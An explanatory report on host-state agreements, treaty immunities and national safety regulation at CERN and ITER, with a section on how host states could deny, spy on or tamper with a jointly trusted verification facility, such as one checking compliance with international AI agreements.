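# Host-state agreements, immunities and the choice of site for international technical facilities

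## What does a host-state agreement do?

A host-state agreement is a treaty between an international organisation and its host state, the state where it has its seat or facilities. The treaty sets the organisation's legal status there, including whether it can own land and sign contracts, whether the police may enter its premises, whether local courts may hear cases against it, and what tax it pays. Lawyers call it a headquarters agreement when it covers the seat. Most of the examples that follow come from two laboratories. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs particle accelerators on a site straddling the Swiss-French border near Geneva. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France, a joint project of seven members that include the United States, Russia and China.

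An international technical facility needs a treaty with its host state because it has no territory of its own, and a state's law normally governs everything on its soil. The other member states pay for it and vote on its programme, but they have no police in the host's territory and no authority over its judges.

Suppose a contractor claims that an international laboratory has not paid for a set of magnets. A local court finds for the contractor and orders the seizure of equipment to cover the debt. An ordinary local firm would have to let in the officer who comes to carry out the order, but whether the laboratory must do so depends on its treaties.

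In June 2008 a plaintiff asked a district court in Zurich to stop the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator, fearing that its collisions would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The suit failed because CERN has treaty immunity in Switzerland, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law-review article on the litigation. By the end of 2009 no court had ruled on whether the collider was dangerous.

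### The rules at the gate

The first concept is legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Without it, the contractor could sue only the member states, and the magnets would have no single owner. CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), gives the organisation personality in the home territories of all its members. A later treaty among CERN's members and partners, the *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004), specifies that this includes the capacity to make contracts, buy and sell property, and take part in legal proceedings. ITER's headquarters agreement, which France published in the Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008), adds the capacity to obtain licences, which a nuclear installation needs. Legal personality also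 allows others to sue the organisation, and the remaining rules deal with that exposure.

Inviolability is the rule that host officials may not enter the premises or seize documents without the organisation's consent. Under CERN's 2004 Protocol, no agent of the public authorities may enter unless the Director-General, the laboratory's chief executive, or an authorised representative expressly agrees. In a fire or similar disaster, when there is no time to ask, the authorities may assume consent. The laboratory may not shelter people wanted by the police. The protection of documents covers the organisation's papers and files in any form, wherever they are and whoever holds them, so officials cannot seize them from the laboratory's lawyer either.

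Immunity from jurisdiction applies earlier. It bars national courts from hearing a case against the organisation, so the judge should have dismissed the contractor's claim before any seizure order existed. The Protocol makes exceptions for road accidents, counter-claims in cases CERN has brought, and the enforcement of certain arbitration awards.

Immunity from execution protects property from seizure, even to enforce a valid judgment. Suppose the officer cannot enter the site and instead tries to freeze the laboratory's account at a local bank, or to stop a lorry carrying its magnets. The inviolability of the site does not extend to the bank or the lorry, but immunity from execution covers property wherever it is. An agreement can make an exception to immunity from court proceedings without making one to immunity from execution. A contractor who wins an arbitration against CERN can go to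 court to enforce the award, but the Protocol has no matching exception to the immunity of CERN's property, although ITER's agreement with France does have one.

A laboratory's staff have functional immunity, which covers only acts done in an official role. A purchasing manager who refuses a contractor's invoice on the laboratory's behalf is immune from a suit over that refusal, even after leaving the job. The ordinary courts can still hear a case against the same manager over unpaid rent or a car crash. Directors-General usually have wider protection, modelled on that of diplomats.

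All of these protections can be waived, meaning that the competent body gives up an immunity in a particular case. At CERN, the Council decides whether to waive the organisation's own immunity, and each member state has one vote. The host can argue for a waiver there but cannot grant one alone. The Director-General decides for individual officials, and the Protocol requires a waiver wherever immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm its purpose. This requirement also covers the immunities of the Director-General and state representatives, but not that of the organisation. At ITER, the Council decides in every case, and for the organisation and its staff it must also find that the waiver would not harm the interests of ITER and its members.

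Immunity does not release an organisation from paying its contractors. Organisations with immunity have to offer another way of settling disputes, and CERN's Protocol requires an arbitration clause in its written contracts, except those with its staff. The leading judgment is *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), from the European Court of Human Rights. The applicants had worked for a considerable time at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, on contracts with outside firms, and asked German labour courts to recognise them as permanent employees of the agency. The German courts refused to hear the claim because the agency had immunity. The European Court unanimously found no violation of the right to a court. It held that a material factor was whether the applicants had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, and that the agency's own appeals board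 was one.

That approach has since spread beyond Europe. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, took up the same balance in its draft guidelines on disputes with international organisations. According to Fife's *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (2026), the drafting committee argued over whether states "should" or "shall" respect immunity and settled on "is to be respected". The committee also widened the text to cover enforcement as well as trial, and added that organisations shall provide appropriate ways of settling disputes. The Commission adopted the guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026 (University of Vienna, *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties*, 2026). In practice, these alternatives to court may still offer objectors little. CERN controls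 the form of any arbitration over its collider, and *The Black Hole Case* concludes that demanding arbitration might well be pointless for them.

### Why members want the host kept out

ITER says its immunities exist for "avoiding any means of pressure or control from a Member or Government". The European Court of Human Rights gave a similar reason in 1999, saying that immunity keeps organisations free from unilateral interference by individual governments. CERN's founding treaty extends this independence to staff, who may not seek or take instructions from any government. Member states must not try to influence them.

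These rules formally bind all members equally, but in practice the host is the member to worry about because only it has officers who can go to the site. Any member that dislikes a decision can vote against it or withhold money, but the host can also send an inspector, refuse a visa or cut off the electricity. Host leverage is what a host can gain from a facility or its members by threatening to delay, block, enter or close the facility.

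A host-state agreement reduces this leverage by making some of the threats unlawful, but it does not remove it entirely. Power lines and roads still run through the host's territory, and the treaties usually contain a security reservation, a clause that lets the host take measures for its own security despite the immunities.

Hosts accept these limits because they want the facility. Under Switzerland's *Host State Act*, an organisation may receive privileges and immunities only if its presence is of special interest to Switzerland. The wish to keep the facility also restrains the host, at least while the host values the facility more than what it might gain by making a threat.

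### Three layers of treaty

The rules on an international organisation's immunity rarely come from a single document. The Swiss foreign ministry's *Immunity of International Organisations* (2026) lists three sources: the organisation's founding statutes, any protocol on privileges agreed among its members, and the headquarters agreement with the host state.

CERN has a founding convention, agreements with its host states and a multilateral protocol on immunities. The 1953 Convention creates the organisation and gives it legal personality, but leaves immunities to later agreements with each member, "if any, as they agree to be necessary". It requires agreements with states that have a laboratory on their territory to also regulate the "special relations" between organisation and host. CERN made such an agreement with Switzerland in 1955 and with France in 1965, when the site spread across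 the border. France and CERN revised theirs in 1972. The multilateral Protocol followed in 2004, because people and equipment were by then moving through all the member states and CERN wanted equal treatment in each. CERN's list of its basic legal texts also includes leases with both hosts and three-way agreements on matters such as radiation safety and emergencies.

These layers can conflict. Under Article 22 of the Protocol, an agreement that CERN has made with a state because of a seat or laboratory there prevails over the Protocol. The members therefore cannot improve CERN's position in a host state by writing a more generous Protocol if the host's own agreement is stricter. Any state can also leave the Protocol on a year's notice, but its departure would not affect a separate host-state agreement.

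ITER needed a separate headquarters agreement with the French government because France did not itself join the ITER Agreement. The European party to that treaty is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which makes Euratom the "Host Party" and France the "Host State". ITER and the French government signed the headquarters agreement in November 2007, and it took effect in April 2008 after the French parliament had approved it. The headquarters agreement made the immunities part of French law, which an officer at Cadarache would have to obey.

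Immunity granted by treaty applies only in states bound by the treaty. According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN would have no immunity in a court in the United States, which hosts none of its laboratories. Plaintiffs who sued in Hawaii to halt CERN's collider met a different obstacle, because the judge found the US government's part in the project too small to bring it under the environmental statute they relied on.

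### A company instead of a treaty organisation

Governments can also share a facility without creating an international organisation. European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a non-profit limited company (a GmbH) under German law. According to European XFEL, the partner governments signed a convention promising to support the facility's construction and operation, and each chose a shareholder. Most of the shareholders are national research bodies, including DESY, the neighbouring German accelerator centre.

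Unlike CERN, the company got its legal personality by registering under German law. According to DESY, it entered the commercial register of the Hamburg District Court on 8 October 2009, seven weeks before the governments signed the convention. DESY was at first the only shareholder, so that the others could join right after the signing. This was quick and simple, and it left the company subject to the law of its host state. Nothing in its legal form would keep out an officer with a seizure order or remove the case from the German courts.

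Partners who trust the host's courts lose little when a facility is run as an ordinary company under those courts' jurisdiction. The arrangement is harder to recommend to rivals, though some have accepted it. Russia agreed to bear 23 percent of the cost of the European XFEL, according to DESY's *The European XFEL GmbH*, while no other international partner took on more than 3.5 percent. Russia's stake was in a company subject to the German courts like any other.

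### When the facility checks on its own members

A physics laboratory can tolerate a host state that has considerable power over it. CERN may not work for military requirements and must publish its results or make them generally available, so an intruder would find little of strategic value in its offices. CERN can also survive a stoppage. In 2008 an electrical fault in the Large Hadron Collider released helium into the tunnel and tore part of the machine from its anchors. This delayed the first collisions by more than a year, but the work then continued.

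A shared verifier is a facility or AI system that rival states jointly rely on to check that each is keeping an agreement. It might be a laboratory that analyses samples from nuclear sites, or a data centre that re-runs part of the computing work two states have declared, to confirm that neither has trained a forbidden AI system. If such a facility lost a year of work, one side could have enough time to break the agreement undetected. The facility would also hold the information its members most want to keep secret, and its findings could start or prevent a crisis.

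The host of a shared verifier poses three dangers. It can stop the verifier from working (denial), through a court order, a closed gate, a refused visa or a cut cable. It can read the secrets that members have entrusted to the verifier (spying). It can also alter the findings (tampering), so that the verifier clears a state that cheated or accuses one that did not.

Arms-control engineers have worked on spying and tampering for decades, under other names. They usually call the state under inspection the "host" and the state that checks it the "monitor". According to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, the host needs assurance that a measuring device will not leak sensitive information, and the monitor needs assurance that the device and its data are genuine. A state that sends its secrets to a shared verifier in a rival's data centre needs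 both assurances, because the rival could read the secrets and falsify the result.

The verifier's staff can also spy on the host. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a rule against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, because inspections there carry a greater risk of leaks. A host would have the same reason to keep foreign staff away from its bases, which narrows the choice of sites.

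Part of the tampering problem has a technical solution. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a paper on work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a system that chains together authentication channels from the different parties. Each party needs to trust only the part it supplied, and nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties collude. The data can stay open to everyone throughout. But the scheme assumes that the measuring system works and that cheating can happen only in the handling of its data, so it does not protect against a host that opens the machine or switches it off.

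The legal rules are similarly uneven. The two immunities protect against denial by lawsuit or seizure. Inviolability makes it unlawful for the host to enter and read or alter anything, but it does not help the members detect a secret entry. Host leverage, as defined above, works mainly through denial, because a threat has no effect unless the other side knows about it. Spying and tampering are most useful to a host while they remain secret, so the absence of recorded diplomatic disputes is weak evidence that they have not happened.

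## What do CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France grant and hold back?

CERN signed its headquarters agreement with the Swiss government on 11 June 1955 (Conseil fédéral suisse, 1955), when it was already building its first laboratory at Meyrin, next to the French border. The agreement has 31 short articles, and later treaties on safety and rescue services build on it.

### What Switzerland grants

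Under Article 1, Switzerland recognises CERN's international personality and its legal capacity in the country. Article 2 grants the immunities that international organisations usually have, as far as CERN's work requires them, and the following articles specify the main ones.

Under Article 3 of the 1955 agreement with Switzerland, no Swiss official may enter CERN's land or buildings without the express consent of the Director-General or an authorised representative. The 2004 *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* has the same rule but lets the authorities presume consent in a disaster. The 1955 agreement has no such exception, but the hosts and CERN later wrote rules for emergencies into a separate treaty. Article 4 of the 1955 agreement makes CERN's archives inviolable, along with every document it owns or holds.

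Article 6 bars all legal action against CERN and its property, wherever the property is and whoever holds it, unless CERN's Council or its delegate formally waives the immunity. A second paragraph, which contains no exceptions, bars search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other seizure or interference by a public authority.

CERN's immunity under the Swiss agreement is wider than under the 2004 Protocol, which covers only official activities and has several exceptions. Since the Swiss agreement prevails over the Protocol, someone hit by a CERN van in Geneva could not rely on the Protocol's exception for road accidents. The victim would depend on CERN waiving its immunity, on the liability insurance that CERN agreed in 1965 to carry, or on the procedure that Article 24 obliges CERN to provide for private disputes.

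In a case between CERN and a consortium of contractors, reported in vLex's *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*, the ruling treated CERN's duty under Article 24 to provide for the settlement of disputes as the counterpart of its immunity from the courts. According to the ruling, international organisations generally regard arbitration as the only suitable method for contract disputes with private parties and, with rare exceptions, see waiving immunity as incompatible with their independence. CERN is therefore unlikely to agree to a trial in a dispute with a contractor.

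Under Article 11, nobody may censor CERN's authenticated official communications, whatever channel they travel by. The article does not mention eavesdropping, which copies a message without holding it back or changing it. To challenge a tapped cable, CERN would have to argue that the tap violates its documents or interferes with its property. That gap would matter a great deal to a shared verifier whose members had sent it secrets.

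### What Switzerland keeps

Under Article 26, nothing in the agreement with Switzerland affects the Federal Council's right to take "toutes les précautions utiles" (all useful precautions) in the interest of Swiss security. The Federal Council decides when precautions are necessary and does not need CERN's consent. It must then contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow so that the two can agree on measures to protect CERN's interests.

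The reservation overrides the whole agreement, including the articles on premises and seizure. On a plain reading, Swiss officers could enter the laboratory without the Director-General's consent if the Federal Council decided that national security required it. The text does not define security. The 2004 Protocol has a similar clause for every state that joins it. Under that clause, the duty to approach the organisation also covers action to maintain public order, but it does not apply where contact is "not practicable".

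Article 25 frees Switzerland from international responsibility for anything CERN or its staff do, or fail to do, in the course of their work. This protects Switzerland against CERN, but a treaty between two parties cannot take away the claims of a third state.

If CERN thought Switzerland had interpreted the security clause too broadly, it could take the dispute to a three-member tribunal under Article 28. Either side can bring a case once direct talks have failed. Switzerland and CERN each appoint one member, and those two choose a president. If they cannot agree, the President of the International Court of Justice appoints the president at their request. The tribunal sets its own procedure. The two sides were to set up the tribunal as soon as the agreement took effect, so CERN would not have to wait for a panel to be assembled during a dispute.

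The article has no rule on whether a Swiss measure stays in force while the tribunal deliberates, and it does not describe the tribunal's decision as binding. The 2004 Protocol has its own tribunal, whose awards are expressly final and binding. If a party fails to appoint a member of that tribunal within two months, the President of the International Court of Justice can appoint one.

Either side may ask to revise the agreement, and if the talks fail, either may end it on two years' notice (Article 30). A government that wants new terms can therefore negotiate knowing that it may withdraw if the talks fail. CERN has the same right but could not use it as easily, because it cannot move its tunnels. Two years is also short compared with the time it takes to build an accelerator. CERN's second laboratory, begun in the early 1970s, was to take eight years (Taittinger, 1972, *Rapport fait au nom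 de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, a report to the French Senate).

### The French agreement

CERN outgrew its Swiss plot within a decade, and for technical reasons it could expand only into France. On 13 September 1965, CERN and France signed a lease and an agreement on CERN's legal status, and France and Switzerland signed a convention. According to an account reproduced by Google Arts & Culture, they signed the lease first.

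The status agreement of 1965 applied only to the leased plot. When CERN decided to build a much larger accelerator, it asked for a status that held throughout France, and the two sides revised the agreement on 16 June 1972. Taittinger explained to the Senate that France also wanted to avoid awkward differences from the Swiss regime. The revised agreement therefore contains most of the protections in that regime, including legal personality, immunity from jurisdiction and the usual tax exemptions. CERN may also issue internal regulations that apply throughout its French site.

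The two regimes still differ in places. In France, inviolability covers only buildings, fenced land and underground installations. Most of the new accelerator was to lie about 40 metres below ground, so its tunnel is inviolable but an unfenced field above it is not. The French text appears to protect communications more strongly, because it makes official correspondence inviolable, whereas the Swiss article forbids only censorship. French agents who opened and copied an official letter before sending it on would seem to breach that inviolability.

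The two hosts kept much the same power over security. Article XXII of the French agreement preserves France's right to take useful measures to protect its security, and CERN must cooperate to avoid harming it. Taittinger's summary mentions no duty for France to contact CERN like the one in the Swiss agreement. Article XXI frees France from international responsibility for CERN's acts, as Article 25 of the Swiss agreement does for Switzerland.

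A long dispute over property tax gives some idea of how France and CERN handle disagreements about the text. Pintat (2015) explained its origins to the Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*. In 1983 the French tax service exempted CERN's pension fund from registration duties on property it bought in France, but it withdrew the exemption in 1991 because the fund had become a separate legal person. In 1997 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled that the fund was legally part of CERN. French officials then granted the fund CERN's exemption from direct taxes, but did not tell CERN that this excluded registration duties.

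The fund bought two buildings in Paris in 2008 and did not pay the 1.2 million euros in duties. Under a settlement signed in April 2013, CERN paid the duties, France compensated it through a contribution, and future purchases became exempt if CERN used them as official premises. France wanted to protect its reputation as a host of international organisations. Disputes over this much money are easy to settle by compromise, so the episode is weak evidence of how either side would behave in a dispute over national security.

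### A border through the laboratory

CERN's site lies in both France and Switzerland, and the two states agreed which country's law applies in the Conseil fédéral suisse's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), to which CERN is not a party. Swiss law applies on the Swiss part of the site and French law on the French part, except where CERN's own agreements provide otherwise. Each state's officers may act only on their own side and must respect CERN's immunities.

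The convention lets officers cross the border in a few cases. If someone commits an offence on the Swiss side and flees to the French side, Swiss officers may in an emergency follow, arrest the suspect and seize evidence there. They must hand the suspect and the evidence to French officers, who can hold the suspect for 48 hours while Switzerland prepares an extradition request. Officers working across the border may use their weapons only in self-defence. A Swiss or French citizen accused of an offence on the other country's side faces trial in their own country.

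The Département politique fédéral's *Echange de lettres des 18 juin/5 juillet 1973* (1973) limits these crossings to the older site around Meyrin and excludes the land that CERN obtained for its larger accelerator. The letters, as later amended, also provide for a tunnel linking the parts of the site and a gate on the French side. Officers of both states control the tunnel and the gate under arrangements agreed with CERN, so the hosts keep some control over movement within the laboratory as well as into it.

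Under Article V of the convention, each host also accepted that the other's civil or military authorities could take whatever measures they considered necessary to protect their own state. These authorities "may" consult each other and CERN but are not required to.

Under the 1965 rule, if a contractor maintained electrical sockets in buildings on both sides of the border, French labour law protected its electricians on the French side and Swiss labour law on the Swiss side. Fabius (2012), in *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation du protocole d'amendement de la convention*, told the French parliament that this had caused confusion and legal uncertainty, and that CERN had asked its host states for a remedy.

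The hosts signed an amendment in October 2010, and it took effect in January 2014. For each contract, CERN now estimates in advance which side of the site will have the larger share of the work. It can measure this by workplaces, installations, floor area or hours of service, as long as the measure is objective. For example, if most of the sockets covered by an electrical contract are in France, French rules on minimum pay, working hours, holidays and safety apply to all the electricians until the contract ends. CERN announces the result in its call for tenders so that bidders can account for it in their prices. Hiring, dismissal and staff representation stay under the older territorial rule.

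The reform lets labour inspectors and immigration police from either host state check the application of their own state's law on the other side of the border, jointly where national law requires it. CERN got a simpler rule, and in return it lets each state's officials inspect more of its site. The arrangement works partly because it concerns contractors, who have no immunity of their own.

### The safety agreement of 2010

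Radiation gives the host states a stronger reason to inspect CERN's site. An accelerator makes some of the material around its beam radioactive, and CERN has to dispose of that material. Until 2010, France and Switzerland supervised this under separate agreements, although the beam crosses the border.

France reviewed the Large Hadron Collider thoroughly. According to *Licensing procedure for LHC* (Roy, 2007), a talk by a CERN safety officer, CERN submitted an 832-page safety report and 135 pages of operating rules. France's nuclear safety authority, the ASN, passed them to its technical institute, which questioned CERN for more than two years in meetings and about 300 pages of faxes. The two sides then agreed on all the major points.

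Roy nevertheless insisted that CERN and France were partners "on equal footing", not an operator and its regulator, although he admitted that the wording of their convention suggested otherwise. He advised international organisations never to waive their rights by agreeing to follow a national licensing scheme. He complained that people still asked too often what France requires of its ordinary nuclear installations.

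CERN (2010) told its Council that different rules applied on the two parts of a site that was technically "a single entity". To address this, France, CERN and the Conseil fédéral suisse (2010) signed a tripartite agreement on 15 November 2010. The French authority ASN welcomed it in *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) as the hosts' first common legal basis for "the control of CERN".

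The three parties carry out the agreement through meetings, held at least twice a year and whenever one party asks. CERN writes its own safety rules and brings them to these meetings for certification. The French and Swiss authorities certify a rule by recognising in writing that it gives guarantees equivalent to those of their national regulations. They must take CERN's operating needs and interests into account.

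When CERN designs a new accelerator, it sends the authorities an impact study and a preliminary safety report. Before the machine starts, it sends a fuller report and the operating rules. The authorities comment, CERN answers, and a final version follows once the machine is running. The agreement does not set out what happens if the authorities refuse to certify. No clause forbids CERN to start the machine without their approval, although a national licence would normally forbid this.

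The authorities also visit the site. They propose dates and topics each year, and all three parties settle the programme at a meeting. Extra visits are possible "if circumstances so dictate", but the text does not provide for surprise inspections. After each visit the authorities send a letter that may contain observations and requests, which CERN must answer. Advance notice would seriously hinder an inspector looking for a concealed fault, but the arrangement is based on the assumption that CERN wants to find the fault too.

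The host states have firmer powers in some matters. CERN needs their permits to import or export radioactive material and relies on them to take its radioactive waste. They accredit the service that measures its workers' radiation doses, and CERN must report significant incidents to them immediately. But CERN decides for itself how to move radioactive material within its fenced sites.

The parties first try to settle any dispute amicably. If that fails, they turn to the President of the CERN Council, and then to a single arbitrator under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Any party may leave the agreement on three years' notice.

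### Can a host stop the machine?

Article 10 of the safety agreement preserves each host state's right to take appropriate measures for its security. In CERN's English draft, these "may include requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities". The parties signed only a French text, in which the host makes "une demande" (a request).

This is most naturally read as a request that CERN could refuse. The same French noun appears in the clauses on meetings and visits, where the authorities make "demandes" and CERN's duty is to respond. The agreement contains no penalty and no procedure for closing a machine, and its preamble gives CERN the main responsibility for safety. CERN's legal position before 2010 also supports this reading. In slides on the organisation's legal status, Gröniger-Voss (2007) wrote that CERN respected the hosts' safety standards in practice but that national authorities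 could take no coercive measures against it.

Other parts of the text weaken that reading. A host's response may include measures other than a request, and Article 10 refers back to the Swiss and French agreements' security reservations, which override CERN's immunities. CERN must also cooperate with each host to avoid harming its security, so a refusal would be hard to defend if the danger were real. A host whose request failed could claim the right to go further, and CERN would have to challenge it afterwards.

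Much would then depend on what counts as security. The agreement defines "sûreté" as the technical precautions that protect workers, the public and the environment, but Article 10 uses a different word, "sécurité", for the interest of the state. A host could hardly invoke Article 10 over a missing document, but it could plausibly do so over a serious release of radiation. The clause's presence in a radiation treaty suggests that the parties had such an event in mind.

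Article 10 therefore gives no power to stop the machine. It provides only a polite first step, and any power to compel CERN would have to come from the older reservations, which are broad and vague. The practical difference may be small, since CERN would have little reason to keep running the machine if a state whose grid, roads and waste depots it uses formally objected.

The hosts' rights are clearer in an emergency. Under a rescue agreement that France, CERN and the Conseil fédéral suisse (2016) signed in December 2016, host rescue services may enter the site on their own initiative after a serious accident, a fire or a similar event that endangers people or a host's security. The Director-General's consent is then deemed given ("est réputé acquis"). The agreement defines an emergency broadly. In the United Nations translation, it is any situation on the site that calls for a rapid response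 and could threaten CERN, either host or the people there.

When a host state enters the site after an accident, CERN normally commands the operation. If the host considers its own security at risk, it takes command and informs CERN. It can also take command for other reasons if it tells CERN what they are. The host must consult CERN on methods, because a hose or a cut cable could ruin equipment that took years to build. During such an operation, the host would in effect control the part of the laboratory where it takes place. The treaty has no special procedure for deciding whether the accident was serious enough to justify entry, only consultation and, later, arbitration.

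### Land

The two host states provide CERN's land. CERN began on 40 hectares in Switzerland and added 40 in France in 1965, at a symbolic rent. For the accelerator of the 1970s, France promised another 411 hectares, while CERN asked Switzerland for about 70. Taittinger recorded that the French parliament passed a law in July 1971 allowing an exceptional procedure so that the land would be ready in time. Immunities could not have supplied this land, so CERN depended on a host government willing to take it from its owners.

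Landowners and neighbours who cannot sue CERN can still sue the state that acquires land for it. In *Girod de l'Ain and Others* (1990), a French case over land for a later underground machine, the issues included whether the environmental studies were adequate and whether France could declare the purchase urgent without amending its agreements with CERN. Such cases challenge a national decree, which CERN's immunity does not cover. Lawsuits in the host's courts can therefore delay a project even if the organisation never appears there.

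The host states also limit what CERN can do with the land. CERN may not build above ground within ten metres of a marked stretch of the border on the French side, or within two metres on the Swiss side, unless both governments make an exception. It needs Swiss consent to transfer its French lease, but Switzerland may refuse only for an important reason.

### Do two hosts weaken each other's hold?

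Having two host states may make CERN safer. Neither state's police can lawfully take over the whole site. If one host abused its position, it would harm the other as well as CERN, and the other could use their shared border, arbitration treaty and extensive dealings to press its complaint.

The beam of the Large Hadron Collider passes through both countries, so it stops if either half of the ring stops. France and Switzerland must each be satisfied with CERN's safety rules, and either can request a suspension. If either host ended its agreement with CERN, the Franco-Swiss convention, which contains the rules on police and contractors, would end on the same date. When an emergency threatens both states, they must consult each other about who takes command.

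A second host state is another government able to interrupt the work, although its presence also increases the diplomatic consequences of doing so. Having two hosts would protect against a stoppage only if each half of the facility could run alone, which might be possible with a pair of data centres but is not with a circular accelerator. The border helps less against spying, since a host with access to one room or cable on its own side may not need to see the rest.

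## How does France regulate ITER, whose site it may not freely enter?

ITER holds a French nuclear licence, and the French nuclear regulator decides when construction may pass certain stages, even though ITER's premises are as inviolable as CERN's. ITER's members accepted French nuclear regulation in their founding treaty. Their reactor will use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and its neutrons will make the surrounding metal radioactive. At CERN, by contrast, France and Switzerland certify the safety rules jointly with the organization and have no clear power to stop its machines.

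### A host outside the treaty

The members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris in November 2006. As the treaty's depositary, the International Atomic Energy Agency published the text in *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2007). Because Euratom signed as the Host Party and France did not sign, Article 12(7) calls for a separate headquarters agreement.

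The French government described a three-level legal structure when it asked parliament to approve that agreement (Sénat, *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord*, 2008). The ITER Organization owns the project, employs the staff and operates the reactor. Fusion for Energy, a European body in Barcelona, answers to the other members for Europe's commitments and passes on Europe's money and components. Agence ITER France, which according to ITER is part of the French atomic energy commission (CEA), carries out some of France's commitments locally.

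Euratom made the commitments about the site itself. An annex to the ITER Agreement requires Euratom, as the Host Party, to provide the land free of charge and adapt the roads from the port of Marseille for the largest components. It must also install a power supply of up to 500 megawatts for short pulses and 120 megawatts continuously, and open an international school for staff's children.

If a French decision cut off that power, the United States or China would have a treaty claim against Euratom but not against France. The claim would also be hard to enforce. Article 25 provides for consultation and then mediation by the chair of ITER's Council, which must finish within sixty days of the first meeting, but it allows arbitration only if both sides agree. The organisation has a better remedy, because under Article 19 of the headquarters agreement either it or France can take an unresolved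 dispute to arbitration. A member with a grievance against France would therefore do best to persuade the Director-General to bring the case, though the Director-General answers to the Council, where Euratom has a seat.

### Immunity with French safety law inside the fence

Article 2 of the headquarters agreement gives ITER legal personality in France, and Article 3 makes its buildings, archives and documents inviolable wherever they are. Article 4 protects it from lawsuits and the enforcement of judgments, with four exceptions: waiver, road accidents, arbitration awards, and deductions from an employee's pay for a debt confirmed by a final court ruling. France may not requisition, confiscate or expropriate ITER's property, except in the first three of those cases. It also may not censor official communications, but the article does not mention eavesdropping, and neither does CERN's agreement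 with Switzerland.

Under Article 14 of the ITER Agreement, the organisation must follow French law on the health and safety of workers and the public, the environment, licences, radiation, nuclear safety and materials, and protection against malicious acts. Article 12(4) adds that the organisation's immunities do not diminish this duty, and Article 16 of the headquarters agreement repeats the point in French law. This exception is narrower than the general security reservations in CERN's agreements with its hosts, which have no equivalent in the ITER Agreement, but it gives France more practical control.

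The exception also affects staff independence. ITER's staff, like CERN's, may not take instructions from any government, but Article 7(6) states this rule "without prejudice to Article 14". A Director-General who carries out a French order on radiation shielding therefore does not break the rule.

A French decree of 9 November 2012 authorised the ITER Organization to create "basic nuclear installation no. 174". The organisation acknowledges in its *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026) that it answers to the French government and the regulator for the installation's safety. French law requires this annual public report, which ITER also submits to a local information commission for comment. ITER's members thus accepted the kind of national licensing scheme that a CERN safety officer had warned against in 2007.

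The regulator was the ASN until 2025, when it merged with its technical institute, the IRSN, to become the ASNR. The ASNR's *Les installations nucléaires de recherche et industrielles diverses* (2026) lists ITER among the research reactors under construction in France. It also includes CERN, with a note that CERN has special checking arrangements because of its "extraterritorial" nature.

France can regulate ITER only in the fields listed in Article 14, which gives it no right to audit ITER's accounts or search an office for evidence of fraud. The broadest field is protection from malicious acts, such as theft and sabotage, because it involves French officials in the site's security. Under the annex to the headquarters agreement, they verify how ITER guards the site and accounts for its nuclear material. The Host Party must also supply the alarm system. This arrangement is convenient at a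 fusion laboratory, but if the building held rivals' secrets, the host would learn a good deal about how to enter unnoticed.

### How inspectors get in

Safety law is hard to enforce if inspectors need the operator's permission for each visit, so Article 3 of the headquarters agreement provides for most of the consent to be given in advance. The French authorities draw up periodic inspection programmes with the Director-General's agreement. Each programme sets a minimum and a maximum number of inspections and includes unannounced ones. The Director-General is deemed to have consented to every inspection within the programme.

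The agreement set a range of five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year and let the French authorities propose a new range after the first twelve months. Visits that the Director-General requests or that follow an anomaly do not count towards the maximum. Any other entry by a French official needs prior consent, which the authorities may presume in a fire or a similar emergency.

The rule on anomalies gives France the most freedom. If an inspector finds that the records for a safety-critical weld are missing, for example, and the French authorities record this as an anomaly, they can return without asking, as often as they like. Their access lasts until they and the Director-General agree that ITER has made every correction they prescribed. The agreement does not define an anomaly, and the French side decides whether one exists. It can also prolong its access by not agreeing that the corrections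 are complete. The visits must still concern the subjects in Article 14, but the limit of ten inspections a year does not apply while an anomaly is unresolved.

Labour inspectors needed an additional protocol to cover their visits to the site. The French parliament approved it in April 2010, and France published it that July. It matters mostly for contractors, since about 6,000 people worked on the site during 2025 and the organisation employed only 1,311 people directly. Another protocol, from 2008, is meant to stop the organisation from leaking classified information that France gives it about the measures for protecting the installation.

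France has used its inspection rights sparingly. The regulator made five nuclear safety inspections in 2025, the lowest number in the original range. After each one, it writes to the Director-General and publishes the letter. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 15 mai 2025* (2025) came six days after a general inspection, and ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 7 août 2025* (2025) came a week after one on design and construction.

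Inspectors have had more trouble obtaining documents than entering the site. In its report on 2021, ASN said it had difficulty obtaining all the documents it requested during one inspection. It also complained that ITER had not reported defects in the welds of its vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fusion reaction. Inspectors cannot seize ITER's documents, because the headquarters agreement makes them inviolable, but ASN can refuse the next authorisation until its inspectors have seen what they need.

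### What France can order

France may order ITER to suspend operations, whereas a CERN host state worried about its security may ask for a machine to be suspended. Article 12 of the annex to ITER's headquarters agreement sets out the procedure. If France and ITER disagree over whether ITER has broken the safety rules, the French authorities first notify ITER of the corrections they consider necessary and set a deadline. If the deadline passes without a solution, they may take or impose any protective measure, including, in urgent cases, suspending the operation of the installations. They need not wait for the deadline if the danger is serious and imminent.

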